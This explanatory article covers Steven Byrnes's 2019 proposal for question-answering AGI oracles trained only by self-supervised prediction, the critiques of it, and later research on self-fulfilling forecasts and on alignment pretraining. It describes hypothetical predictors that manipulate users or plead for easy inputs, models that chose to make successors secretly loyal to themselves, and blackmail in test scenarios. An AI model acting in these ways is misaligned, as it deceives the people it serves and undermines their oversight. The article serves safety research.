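# Steven Byrnes on self-supervised learning as a safer path to AGI

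## The 2019 proposal: a question-answering AGI trained only to predict

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match or exceed people at all kinds of intellectual work. In July and August 2019, he proposed that an AGI might be safer if its makers trained it only to predict hidden parts of its data and then used it only to answer questions. He set out the idea in two essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked discussion sites for AI safety. Within two weeks of the second essay, he described a possible flaw in its central argument, and he later came to doubt that prediction alone would produce AGI.

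Byrnes earned his doctorate at Berkeley and did postdoctoral work in applied physics at Harvard. In 2019 he worked full-time at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory in the Boston area, while also writing about AI. AGI safety became his main work in 2021. Foresight Institute's profile, *Steven Byrnes*, lists him as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, where he studies the overlap of neuroscience and AGI safety.

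### Prediction as a way of learning

In self-supervised learning, engineers hide part of a body of data and train a system to predict that part from the rest. To predict a film of a falling rock a few seconds ahead, for example, the system must have learned that rocks stop when they reach the ground. If a person in a film says they are about to sit down, a good system will predict that they move toward a chair rather than start dancing. The system makes these predictions with a learned internal model, called a world-model.

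In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the system acts, receives a reward signal, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Enough of this training tends to produce an agent, an AI that chooses its outputs for their expected effects on the world. An oracle only answers questions, but that restriction alone does not make it safe. Armstrong and O’Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warned that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers. Byrnes hoped that a system trained purely on prediction would never acquire that motive.

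The summer of 2019 was a natural time to think about this. In February, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of web pages, which could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs. The *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, listed new scores of 89.0 and 90.4 on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. These scores came two and a half years after a researcher had correctly predicted, in January 2017, that scores of 80 or 90 percent would not be reached within two years. The same issue announced that Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, was offering $1000 for good questions to put to an oracle.

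Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had argued for prediction with a well-known analogy. If intelligence is a cake, self-supervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) is the icing, and RL is the cherry. He reasoned that self-supervised learning provides more feedback. In RL, the reward is a single number that arrives occasionally, whereas a self-supervised learner gets feedback on every hidden word or pixel it predicts, and the supply of data is practically unlimited. LeCun also noted that self-supervised learning had so far worked better for text than for images and video.

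Byrnes agreed that self-supervised learning is the cake, largely because of evidence from the brain. Someone who gulps orange juice expecting water gets a jolt, which means the brain must have been predicting the taste in detail. He added that children in most cultures learn by watching adults for long stretches, that babies understand a good deal before they can move well enough to experiment, and that some late talkers, himself included, begin with full sentences. These observations suggest that people learn much without trial and error. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the brain's machinery is dispensable, and Byrnes granted that human intelligence also involves rewards and interaction with the environment. He considered an AGI made by self-supervised learning alone, "all cake, no cherries, no icing", a real possibility but far from certain.

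### An oracle with no concept of itself

Byrnes's first attempt at a safe design was *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, posted on 22 July 2019. He imagined a system that builds a predictive model of, say, everything on the internet, without giving itself a special place in that model. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer. But it will not conclude that the project is "me", because its world-model has no entry for "me".

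To get a cure for cancer from the system, the operators would have a program search its world-model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The output might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy. The operators would then combine the therapies themselves. Byrnes thought such a system could not manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself. To affect the world on purpose, it would need to know both what it is doing and what the consequences would be. People can hardly keep a system that reads the news from learning the consequences, so he proposed keeping it from knowing what it is doing.

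Byrnes foresaw a problem with using the oracle repeatedly. Once the oracle is famous for the cancer cure, the most likely story about an Alzheimer's cure may be that the oracle in Mexico finds it, and the system would then be predicting its own answers. He suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle, and he repeated this suggestion in the August essay.

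One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one. The commenter argued that training for good predictions would favour a self-model, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. Byrnes's three examples of self-unaware systems were a descendant of GPT-2, an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, and a hypothetical computer running Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. The commenter expected the first two to model themselves, and remarked that the second sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware. Byrnes partly conceded, adding a correction to the essay that said he had got the Solomonoff example wrong, since the method selects a predictive algorithm that might well be self-aware. He also withdrew his claim that any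 deterministic computation without further inputs counts as self-unaware, and called the whole essay brainstorming.

Another commenter questioned whether a system's ignorance of itself is enough to make it safe, since evolution has no self-concept and has still produced organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied by distinguishing chance from foresight, a distinction that also matters for his later writing. A population of bacteria gets a useful mutation by chance and then keeps it, while a person can foresee that an action will be useful and take it the first time. He considered foresight about the physical world the real danger, and thought that it required self-knowledge. The commenter countered with a program whose only goal is to have zeros in its memory. By chance it gets through a security hole into more memory, then onto the network, where garbage traffic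 brings back more zeros, and it ends up flooding the Earth with lethal radiation. The commenter admitted that this takes a lot of luck. It also requires every step to yield more zeros than the last, and the early steps would give the operators some warning. Byrnes had the better argument in this exchange, but he still had no method for keeping a capable predictor ignorant of itself, which was the earlier objection.

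### What prediction was supposed to make easier

By 7 August, Byrnes had stopped relying on self-unawareness for safety. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), which replaced the July essay, he called the extreme self-unaware design unnecessary and possibly harmful to performance, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He now relied on how the system is trained and used to make it safe. He saw three advantages of this approach over RL.

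In Byrnes's proposal, training does not shape the system's output channel. Reinforcement learning optimises a world-model together with the channel through which it acts. Self-supervised learning produces a more or less bare world-model, and the designers can decide afterwards how to connect it to the world. The predictor outputs guesses about hidden data during training, but Byrnes regarded this as incidental to its eventual job.

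The designers also don't need to specify a reward for the task they care about. Training a question-answerer by RL means rewarding good answers, but nobody knows the answers to the most important questions, so the trainers may reward mistakes. The system may also learn to pursue a proxy for the reward, or to influence the reward itself, for instance through self-fulfilling prophecies. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had attributed part of the difficulty to users understanding their own objectives only implicitly, and proposed that the system learn the reward function too. Byrnes wanted to avoid the problem. Self-supervised learning has its own training signal, predicting hidden parts of the data, but he treated it purely as a way to build the world-model. Making the model useful would then mean "building an interface, not building an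 intelligence". He thought this would be easier than designing the reward, though still not easy.

The remaining advantage is that a model trained on what people have written and filmed learns human language, the world, how the two correspond, and what people normally want and do. Such a model would predict the sort of cure for a disease that human researchers look for, whereas a superintelligent biologist with alien motives might exploit a loophole in the definition of a cure. Byrnes noted that this helps with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it.

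### The four constraints

A bare predictor is not very useful, and Byrnes thought it "very easy to wander into dangerous territory" when building something around it. He therefore offered four constraints as a starting point:

1. People use the system only as an oracle.
2. They ask it only counterfactual questions that do not refer to the system, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without AGIs. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, which Armstrong had written about, and to steer the answers towards things people would plausibly do.
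3. The designers fix the training data before training starts, including which bits the system must predict and in what order. After training they lock the world-model, so that it learns nothing while answering. The system may not ask follow-up questions, request more data or run simulations in other software.
4. Questions and answers pass through a wrapper around the existing prediction interface, and the designers build no new interface into the world-model.

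Byrnes was fairly sure that some of these constraints were stricter than necessary, and acknowledged that he might have left out something important. The fourth constraint fits poorly with his point about the output channel. If the answers come out through the prediction interface, they use a channel that training did shape. The users should be protected because training never scored this channel on the effects of its outputs, and that depends on the third constraint.

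Byrnes's safety claim was only that the system would not use its world-model for foresighted planning towards real-world consequences. He called such planning the worst thing that can go wrong, though not the only one. An oracle that satisfied the claim could still be mistaken, and people could still misuse its correct answers.

### Why fixed data should not teach a system to seek easier data

Byrnes expected readers to object in particular that a system built to predict hidden bits might manipulate or threaten people, or hack itself, to receive files of all zeros, which are trivial to predict. His answer depends on the mechanics of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

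Let *c* be the visible part of a training example, *m* the hidden part, and *θ* the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the usual penalty is

L(θ) = −log p(m | c; θ),

which is large when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Gradient descent then changes the model by a small step,

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L(θ) indicates how to alter the model so that it would have done better on this example, whose answer already exists. Under the third constraint the designers chose every *c* and *m* in advance, so nothing the model outputs can alter a later example. The update accordingly has no term for "this output led to an easier file afterwards". Byrnes, borrowing a word from Armstrong, called the pressure backwards-facing.

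A tendency to seek easy files might appear by accident. If it makes the current prediction worse, gradient descent removes it. If it makes no difference to the current prediction, later steps are as likely to erase it as to keep it. Gradient descent never strengthens the tendency, because seeking easy files doesn't improve predictions when the data is fixed.

The system will still exploit any clue to the hidden bits, including unintended ones. Byrnes gave a deliberately silly example: if a computer took longer to read ones from memory than zeros, a predictor with access to the timing would learn to use it. He did not consider this malign, since the system is only finding a pattern, and he thought ordinary cybersecurity practice could prevent such leaks.

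The argument correctly describes what training rewards, so long as the data really is fixed. But it relies on gradient descent, which brain-like algorithms do not use. Byrnes guessed that AGI would more probably come from algorithms closer to the brain's than from a vastly larger version of GPT-2's architecture, the Transformer, and he said only that he expected these, too, to be unlikely to optimise forwards. The argument also leaves largely open what a finished model might compute for other reasons. One commenter worried that "daemons", or goal-pursuing processes, could arise inside a predictor because predicting people who plan may require something that plans. Byrnes answered that he pictured the world-model as a passive store of concepts and relations, which a known algorithm reads and edits. This picture does not fit a Transformer very well, because a Transformer's learned numbers largely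 determine what it computes. By late August, in the discussion under *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes was questioning the gradient argument he had made a few weeks before.

### The Alzheimer's question

Byrnes wanted to be able to ask the model for the most likely way a human might find a cure for Alzheimer's if the world had no AGIs. This example drew the most useful criticism. He expected the cure to work, because the model would have learned how the world behaves, and to be the kind people want, because it would also have learned what people look for.

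A commenter agreed that a model trained on human language picks up a good deal of common sense. Such a model has learned that curing Alzheimer's does not mean setting off the world's nuclear arsenals, which a machine that knew nothing about people might do to bring about the outcome "no more Alzheimer's". But the commenter added that curing Alzheimer's is hard, and that unless the cure is already implicit in the learned model, finding it takes a long chain of logical steps to narrow down the possibilities. This process is a search, which can return strange solutions that score well for the wrong reasons.

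Byrnes replied that search would be an essential part of any advanced self-supervised system. Given the beginning of a proof and time to think, it would search through mathematical concepts before guessing how the proof continues. He considered this no more sinister than a program searching a text for a word. He would worry if the search seized extra computing power or produced manipulative answers, but he saw no way for either to happen under his constraints. The commenter clarified that even a search with no harmful aim can find a plan with a disastrous side effect. Once the system searched deeply through outcomes for one in which Alzheimer's goes away, much of the common sense it inherited from human language would no longer protect the user.

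Byrnes had imagined such a case in July. Asked for a scenario in which cancer is cured, the oracle describes a treatment but leaves out, as an irrelevant detail, that it is also a plague that will wipe out humanity. His remedy in that essay, which he repeated in August in his replies to the commenter, was to ask further questions. Users would ask how the drug works and how it would change a typical person's life over twenty years, and they could trust the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative. In July he had also proposed checking that the system does not give the scenario an outlandishly small probability. The wording of his question also helps, because it asks for something a human might plausibly do, not for any route to the outcome. The probability check and the follow-up questions both become weaker safeguards as problems get harder. If no human is likely to cure Alzheimer's soon,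 every scenario that contains a cure is improbable, and the search has to choose among cases where the model's probabilities are least reliable. Follow-up questions reveal only the dangers that somebody thinks to ask about or that happen to appear in the model's answers.

The commenter's other objection was that a text predictor outputs what people would say. If a hypothetical "GPT-3" (the real one came a year later) were trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's, it would repeat what people have written about curing the disease. Byrnes disagreed, using the example of a journal article with a gap in it: "We looked at the treated cell in the microscope and it appeared to be ____". Understanding biology better would improve the system's guess, even after it understood biology better than any human. To get new knowledge, one would pose the same kind of question about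 an experiment that nobody has run.

The commenter granted that training could push a system past human understanding, but replied that the system would still use that understanding to continue the text as its writers would. Where human writing on a subject is unreliable, the system learns to be unreliable in the same way. The microscope example works because the writers had looked at a real cell, which determined the missing word. No such observation determines how to complete the prompt Byrnes had suggested in July, "In 2030 scientists finally discovered a cure for cancer, and it was …". Anyone who had written that sentence by 2019 was writing fiction or speculation, so a good predictor would continue it as fiction or speculation, whatever it knew about cancer.

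Byrnes accepted that getting the knowledge out was "a hard and open problem", and had already listed it among the essay's open questions. He suggested two approaches. The trainers could attach a special marker to, say, the fifty clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, then put the same marker in front of their own questions, in the hope that the system had learned to associate it with truth and insight. But humans wrote those articles, and the marker would have to get the system to go beyond anything in them. Instead of using text prediction, engineers could also build a separate interface to read what the system has learned directly from its world-model. Byrnes had no idea what such an interface would look like, and building one would break his fourth constraint.

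## How a predictor could start choosing answers for their effects

On 20 August 2019, thirteen days after arguing that a pure predictor would have no reason to manipulate anyone, Byrnes described how one might do so anyway. *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, which he again called brainstorming, keeps the same training signal and changes only the setting. Manipulation could arise in what he called an interactive environment, where the system's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states.

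The language models of 2019 did not learn in an interactive environment. Their makers downloaded the documents beforehand and presented them in an order that did not depend on the model's guesses. Byrnes thought people would almost certainly change this because it would be useful. Operators might ask an advanced predictor to fill the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___", then train it on journal articles about whatever material it named so that it could answer more detailed questions. An interactive environment could also arise by accident. An engineer watching the predictions during training might change what the system reads next because of one of them, or somebody might inspect its logs and restart it with different data. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is also interactive, since the user's next message depends on the last reply.

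Byrnes assumed a fairly favourable case, in which the designers know the learning algorithm and only the world-model's contents are hard to interpret. He set aside automated searches for new learning algorithms, which he thought might produce an agent posing as a predictor.

### How a later article can change an earlier word

A system trained only to predict the next word can still benefit from considering what comes after it. Whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word after that. Someone who notices that a commercial break is starting on television can better predict the next frame, and has also roughly predicted the next few minutes. Byrnes expected capable predictors to work this way, considering several hypotheses about what is going on in a file and where it is heading, picking the one that best "hangs together", and using it to predict the hidden word.

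A predictor can start choosing answers for their effects when its hypotheses include text that the answer itself will bring about. Suppose the solar-cell system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and has learned from experience that articles about its chosen material will follow. Articles on pyrite tend to be weird and implausible, while those on hematite are clear and sensible. Expecting strange articles makes the pyrite hypothesis less plausible to the system, so it answers "hematite". This is a manipulative prediction because the system chose the answer partly for its effects.

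The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of the likeliest article, given that answer | Probability of answer and that article together | Probability of the answer with any article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrite | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Hematite | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.4 |

A system that looks for the single most probable story compares 0.006 with 0.020 and picks hematite. But some article is certain to follow either answer, so the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles *d* add up to 1:

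Σ P(pyrite, d) = P(pyrite) × Σ P(d | pyrite) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Pyrite is still the more likely answer. It scores lower in the first comparison only because the articles that might follow it are more varied, so each one is less probable.

In Byrnes's other example, which involves an accidental interaction, the system is completing "Today, the EU passed a law ___". It could continue with something about corn subsidies, or with a plea that it is trapped in a GPU (the type of chip on which such systems run) and needs zeros as input, followed by a long row of zeros. The plea is very improbable, but if the system believes it would work, and long rows of zeros are common in its training data, everything after the plea is easy to predict. Over a long enough passage, the high probability of the zeros can outweigh the low probability of the plea, so a system that scores whole continuations could choose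 the plea. Byrnes thought this was more likely in the middle of a very confusing file, where no ordinary continuation is plausible.

### Replies from interstice and Abram Demski

A commenter called interstice answered the two examples separately. Interstice saw the solar-cell case as a familiar problem with generative models, which can go wrong when asked for the single most probable sequence. The remedy is to sample from the model's probability distribution instead. In the table's example, the system would then answer "pyrite" six times in ten, matching the probability it assigns to that word, regardless of what comes later. Interstice added that such a distribution is not hard to build, because even a simple network trained to predict sequences represents one. Sampling would also deal with the GPU example, because the plea would appear only with its own tiny probability.

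Interstice answered the GPU example with Byrnes's own argument about gradient descent from *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. According to that argument, the plea is a wrong guess when the model makes it, so training makes the plea less likely, along with any abstract idea that led to it. Interstice accepted that manipulative prediction could be a problem in principle, but said it did not seem to occur in recent systems.

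Byrnes added a note to the essay conceding that the inference against pyrite is illogical. He still worried that engineers would build systems that search by rules of thumb and lack a consistent set of probabilities. People commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and he expected AGIs to make similar mistakes unless designers worked to prevent them.

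Byrnes was still sympathetic to the gradient argument, but now suggested that habits that each help predict the next word could combine to produce manipulation, even if training didn't reward it. A good predictor looks for patterns in all the data it can reach, which may include traces of its own processing. It also looks for connections between those patterns, and might find that its own processing resembles the memory of an AGI. Finally, it considers anything that could affect the upcoming data.

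Another commenter, apparently the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, partly supported each of them. A system that reasons its way to a prediction has not yet worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. When it finds an inconsistency among its probabilities, it may not know which one to change, so we can't assume it will avoid an inference just because the inference is illogical. But a system that learns only the probability of the next word given the preceding ones gains no information by looking ahead. Looking ahead might give it information if it were searching for good explanations of what it had already read, or if it had learned to fill blanks anywhere in a text and checked its forward guesses against its backward ones. The commenter was still not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour, and said that finding out requires working through specific learning algorithms.

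### Changing the wrong probability

After the exchange with interstice, Byrnes restated his worry in a form that doesn't involve whole stories or searches. In this version, a system considers *x* likely and *y* unlikely, then learns that *x* reliably causes *y*. In the solar-cell case, *x* is the answer "pyrite" and *y* is an article about pyrite. The system should raise its probability for *y* and keep its probability for *x* unchanged. Byrnes hypothesizes that it will sometimes lower its probability for *x* instead.

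If *x* always brings about *y*, then *y* must be at least as probable as *x*. Suppose a system gives *x* a probability of 0.6 and *y* a probability of 0.1 (invented numbers). It can restore consistency by raising P(y) to at least 0.6 or by cutting P(x) to 0.1 or less. Consistency alone doesn't determine which change is right, so the system also needs information about which estimate has better support. Byrnes pointed out that people often get this wrong, for instance when they reject a claim about AGI just because its consequences would be bizarre. He expected a practical system to hold some beliefs without access to the reasons for them, and he thought the choice was "probably literally unsolvable" in those cases. He still expected the system to do better than chance.

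A system that fills in blanks can often use later text as evidence about an earlier word. If a finished document has a blank and then three pages about hematite, those pages are good evidence that the missing word is "hematite". The inference fails when the pages haven't been written yet and their topic will depend on the system's answer. The system could therefore learn this inference from finished documents, where it helps, and keep using it in an interactive environment.

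Another commenter asked what had happened to the incentive in the original story, which was to steer the world towards data that is easier to predict. Byrnes admitted that he was unsure what the system would steer towards and kept changing his mind. His main guess was that it would favor inputs it considers typical, because an unlikely *y* would make it less likely to choose an answer that causes that *y*. His second guess was that it would favor unambiguous inputs, as in the table. If one answer leads to any of 500 slightly different texts and another leads to exactly one, that one text may be the most likely single outcome even though the 500 together are more likely.

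Interstice had the better argument about the models interstice had in mind. A Transformer trained to predict the next word outputs a probability for every candidate, and sampling from those probabilities doesn't compare finished stories. Some risk comes from how engineers extract the answers. A beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, can reproduce the error in the table if it runs past the answer into the articles. The gradient argument also may not cover the solar-cell example, which Byrnes had set in a "vaguely brain-like" system. His restated worry may therefore still apply to predictors that use rules of thumb to reason about the effects of their own answers.

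A flaw of this kind would fall short of the manipulative, goal-seeking agent that Byrnes warned about. He allowed that many manipulative predictions would be harmless and that a system might optimise only weakly for the effects of its outputs, but he suspected that the error could lead to catastrophe. For that to happen, the error would have to repeatedly bias the system's outputs in the same direction and draw on its full ability to plan. The pyrite example shows a biased choice between two words, and Byrnes did not explain in detail how such a bias would grow into a plan.

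### Four kinds of remedy

Byrnes's first remedy was to keep the system from modeling its environment as interactive. It could come to do so through experience or reasoning, and the first seemed manageable to him. Good cybersecurity should keep the system from stumbling on accidental interactions. For deliberate ones, designers could set the training data in advance, as he had already proposed. They could also restore the network to an earlier state between an answer and the data that depends on it, or put a "newfile" marker between the two and clear the system's short-term memory there. They could then check that the world-model treats the text before and after the marker as unrelated. He expected all of these methods to be messier than they sound, but was willing to bet that at least one would work.

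Byrnes told a commenter that the possibility keeping him up at night was that the system would work out by reasoning that its outputs could have effects. An AGI that knows a lot about the world and something about its own workings would naturally realise that it is an AGI. It would know how people use AGIs, and could infer that somebody may be reading its outputs and reacting to them. It could infer this even if no such interaction had ever happened and the designers had never intended one. Fixing the training data doesn't stop the system from believing that its outputs might change what it reads later.

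Byrnes saw three ways to block the inference, and none satisfied him. Designers could remove everything about AGIs and their uses from the data, which seemed to him "utterly impossible". They could have an overseer watch the world-model as it forms and delete any link between the system's own operations and its knowledge of AGIs, but he didn't know how to build one. Or they could return to the self-unaware design of his July essay, which he still liked but couldn't specify precisely.

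The second kind of remedy lets the system know about the interaction but keeps that knowledge out of its predictions. Designers might limit how far ahead the system looks, so that it stops before any data its answer could affect. Byrnes thought this was easy to do for deliberate interactions, where the designers know when the new data will arrive, but very hard for accidental ones. Designers might also find practical rules of thumb that lack the bias.

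Another option is to isolate the system while it learns. Byrnes imagined training it in an underground bunker under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Any attempt at manipulation would then reach nobody. After training, the designers would take the system out and build a question-answering oracle around its world-model. They would still have to ensure it contained no "manipulative booby-traps", which Byrnes hoped would be easier than anticipating every possible interaction. But people read an oracle's answers and act on them, so isolation protects against manipulation much better during training than during use.

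Byrnes's last resort was to give up on a pure predictor and build an agent with the right goals. An AI that chooses outputs for their effects needs a correctly specified goal, even if that goal is only to answer questions, because rewiring the questioner's brain might otherwise count as achieving it.

### The experiment Byrnes asked for

Byrnes asked his readers to find out by experiment whether Transformer language models make manipulative predictions, and under exactly what conditions. He said he didn't know the answer. A commenter later turned his "a" or "an" example into a test of GPT-3 and reported that the model probably does look ahead. This result supports the first step of Byrnes's argument, but a predictor that correctly weighed every noun that might follow would pass the same test without choosing anything for its effects.

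A closer test would be to train a model on data in which each answer determines the text that comes next, then make the text after one answer more or less predictable while keeping everything else the same. A sound predictor would give "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 however unpredictable the pyrite articles became. If Byrnes was right, the probability would fall as the articles became less predictable.

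### What models learn from text about AI

Recent experiments tested a different effect, in which writing about AI influences how an AI trained on it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text and a second version on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

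The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action, first on questions with matching documents written by the team and then on questions without them.

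| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the advantage lasted through further training on conversations and preferences. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy the AIs described in their training text. The models were small, and they were tested only on choosing between two written options.

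Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment, but it does not involve the mechanism Byrnes described, because no answer in the experiment changed the model's next input. The models had learned from text how an AI assistant tends to behave, which a model could have learned without representing that its outputs have consequences. The filtered version also does not test Byrnes's "utterly impossible" option of removing everything about AGIs, because the researchers deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI. The results do bear on his hope that a predictor would absorb human norms from human writing, since that writing includes text about machines, which affects what a model predicts a machine will do.

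Other experiments give mixed results on how far this influence extends. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the company's written principles for its AI, Claude. In a fictional test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it did so 19% of the time, down from 65%. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained a larger model on documents from Tice and colleagues and then trained it to reason. The good and bad documents still led to different scores on the original multiple-choice questions, though the gap was smaller, but they made no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

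Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little contrary training can undo the effect of alignment midtraining on a model's decisions. They trained a model on documents about AI dispatchers who assign trading ships by a charter of rules instead of by profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often.

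## Self-fulfilling predictions and the 2021 case for training on fixed answers

In the mechanism Byrnes described in August 2019, a predictor manipulates people because it reasons badly about its own answers. A predictor that reasons well can also shape events if people act on its forecasts and its makers score it on what happens next. The sociologist Robert Merton named the underlying effect the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, Merton defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

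### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and let *f(p)* be the probability of a run once readers have seen it. The forecast is accurate only if

p = f(p),

which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. In an invented example, readers stay calm if the forecast is below 50%, which leaves a 5% chance of a run. At 50% or above they rush to the bank, and the chance becomes 99%. Both 0.05 and 0.99 are then accurate forecasts.

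The scoring method can favour one of them. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The expected scores are

0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06.

Higher scores are better, so a forecaster selected for its score will publish 0.99 and cause the bank run. The score rises as the outcome becomes more certain, and nothing in it refers to banks.

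Developers train large language models on this same score with the sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its real beliefs. They proved that this guarantee fails once the forecast affects the outcome, and that the best-scoring forecast is then usually inaccurate. For example, if an event's probability is 30% plus half the published forecast (again, invented numbers), the only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected score of −0.67. Publishing 80% raises the real probability to 70%, so the forecast is ten points too high, but its expected score is better, at −0.64.

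A different score helps only in limited cases. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to design a score whose best forecasts are as close to accurate as one likes. But such a score must penalise errors near some probabilities vastly more than errors near others, and when there are several fixed points, it still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

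Changing the training procedure works better. Trainers can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while they adjust the forecast, then see how the world responds to the new forecast and adjust again. If each adjustment is complete, the forecasts follow

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

The paper has its own bank example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under this procedure, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both end up accurate, and neither was selected for making the world easier to predict, but depositors in the second case still face a 90% chance of a bank run.

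### The Predict-O-Matic and the counterfactual oracle

In October 2019, two months after Byrnes's essays, Abram Demski raised these problems on the Alignment Forum in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a general-purpose prediction machine. When several predictions would each come true if announced, the one the machine announces determines which future occurs.

Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered money for a good objection to the more reassuring view that the machine has no special tendency to make its own predictions come true, because its world-model may contain the machine, but only as one more object. Demski replied with the case of someone who often asks the machine what they will do next and often does what it predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, and the machine learns these regularities,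 especially the predictions that work well as suggestions. The person and the machine reach a fixed point together, even though the learning algorithm never searches for one. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, described a simpler way for the machine to reach a fixed point by accident, in which operators who keep getting different answers to the same question go on asking until the answer stops changing.

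Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that gradient descent will favour a model that finds fixed points if the model's predictions affect the data that trainers score it against. Finnveden thought this behaviour probably would not appear if trainers used only data that the model could not affect and then froze the model, as Byrnes's constraints from August 2019 had required.

In a 2017 paper, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a way to train on future events while removing the forecast's influence on them. The operators seal randomly chosen answers so that nobody reads them, and they score the oracle only on those answers. The oracle therefore cannot improve its score by influencing readers. The bank forecaster would learn to estimate how likely a run would be if the newspaper published nothing, and that estimate may be wrong once the newspaper prints it.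 The design also depends on the seal, and Byrnes later pointed out that a sealed answer might still reach the world through some side channel.

### Three recommendations from 2021

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, published on 30 June 2021, Byrnes asked whether a world-model trained by prediction could be a safe component of an AGI that also plans and acts. He no longer hoped to build an AGI out of prediction alone. He called a proof that the component was safe only "an infinitesimal step" towards making the whole system safe.

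He first recommended training on answers that are already fixed, which he called postdiction. People had written most of GPT-3's training texts years earlier, so no guess could change the next word. In the earlier notation, *f(p)* is then the same for every *p*, and a proper score rewards only accuracy. Byrnes argued that brains learn this way too. Someone who opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver is surprised by light that has already reached the eye. A train passenger, by contrast, might predict at 8:00 that they will arrive early, then arrive late at 9:15. To learn from that real prediction, they would have to reconstruct what they were thinking at 8:00 and work out what they should have thought then. Byrnes believed that few people except unusually careful forecasters do this.

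A system trained on postdiction can still learn to predict the distant future. Suppose a shopper drives to a grocery store to buy bread and finds a "closed" sign. They were wrong about what they would see at the door, and also wrong in their longer-range expectation that they would drive there and buy bread. A learner that corrects both short and long patterns as evidence arrives gradually gets better at long-range forecasts.

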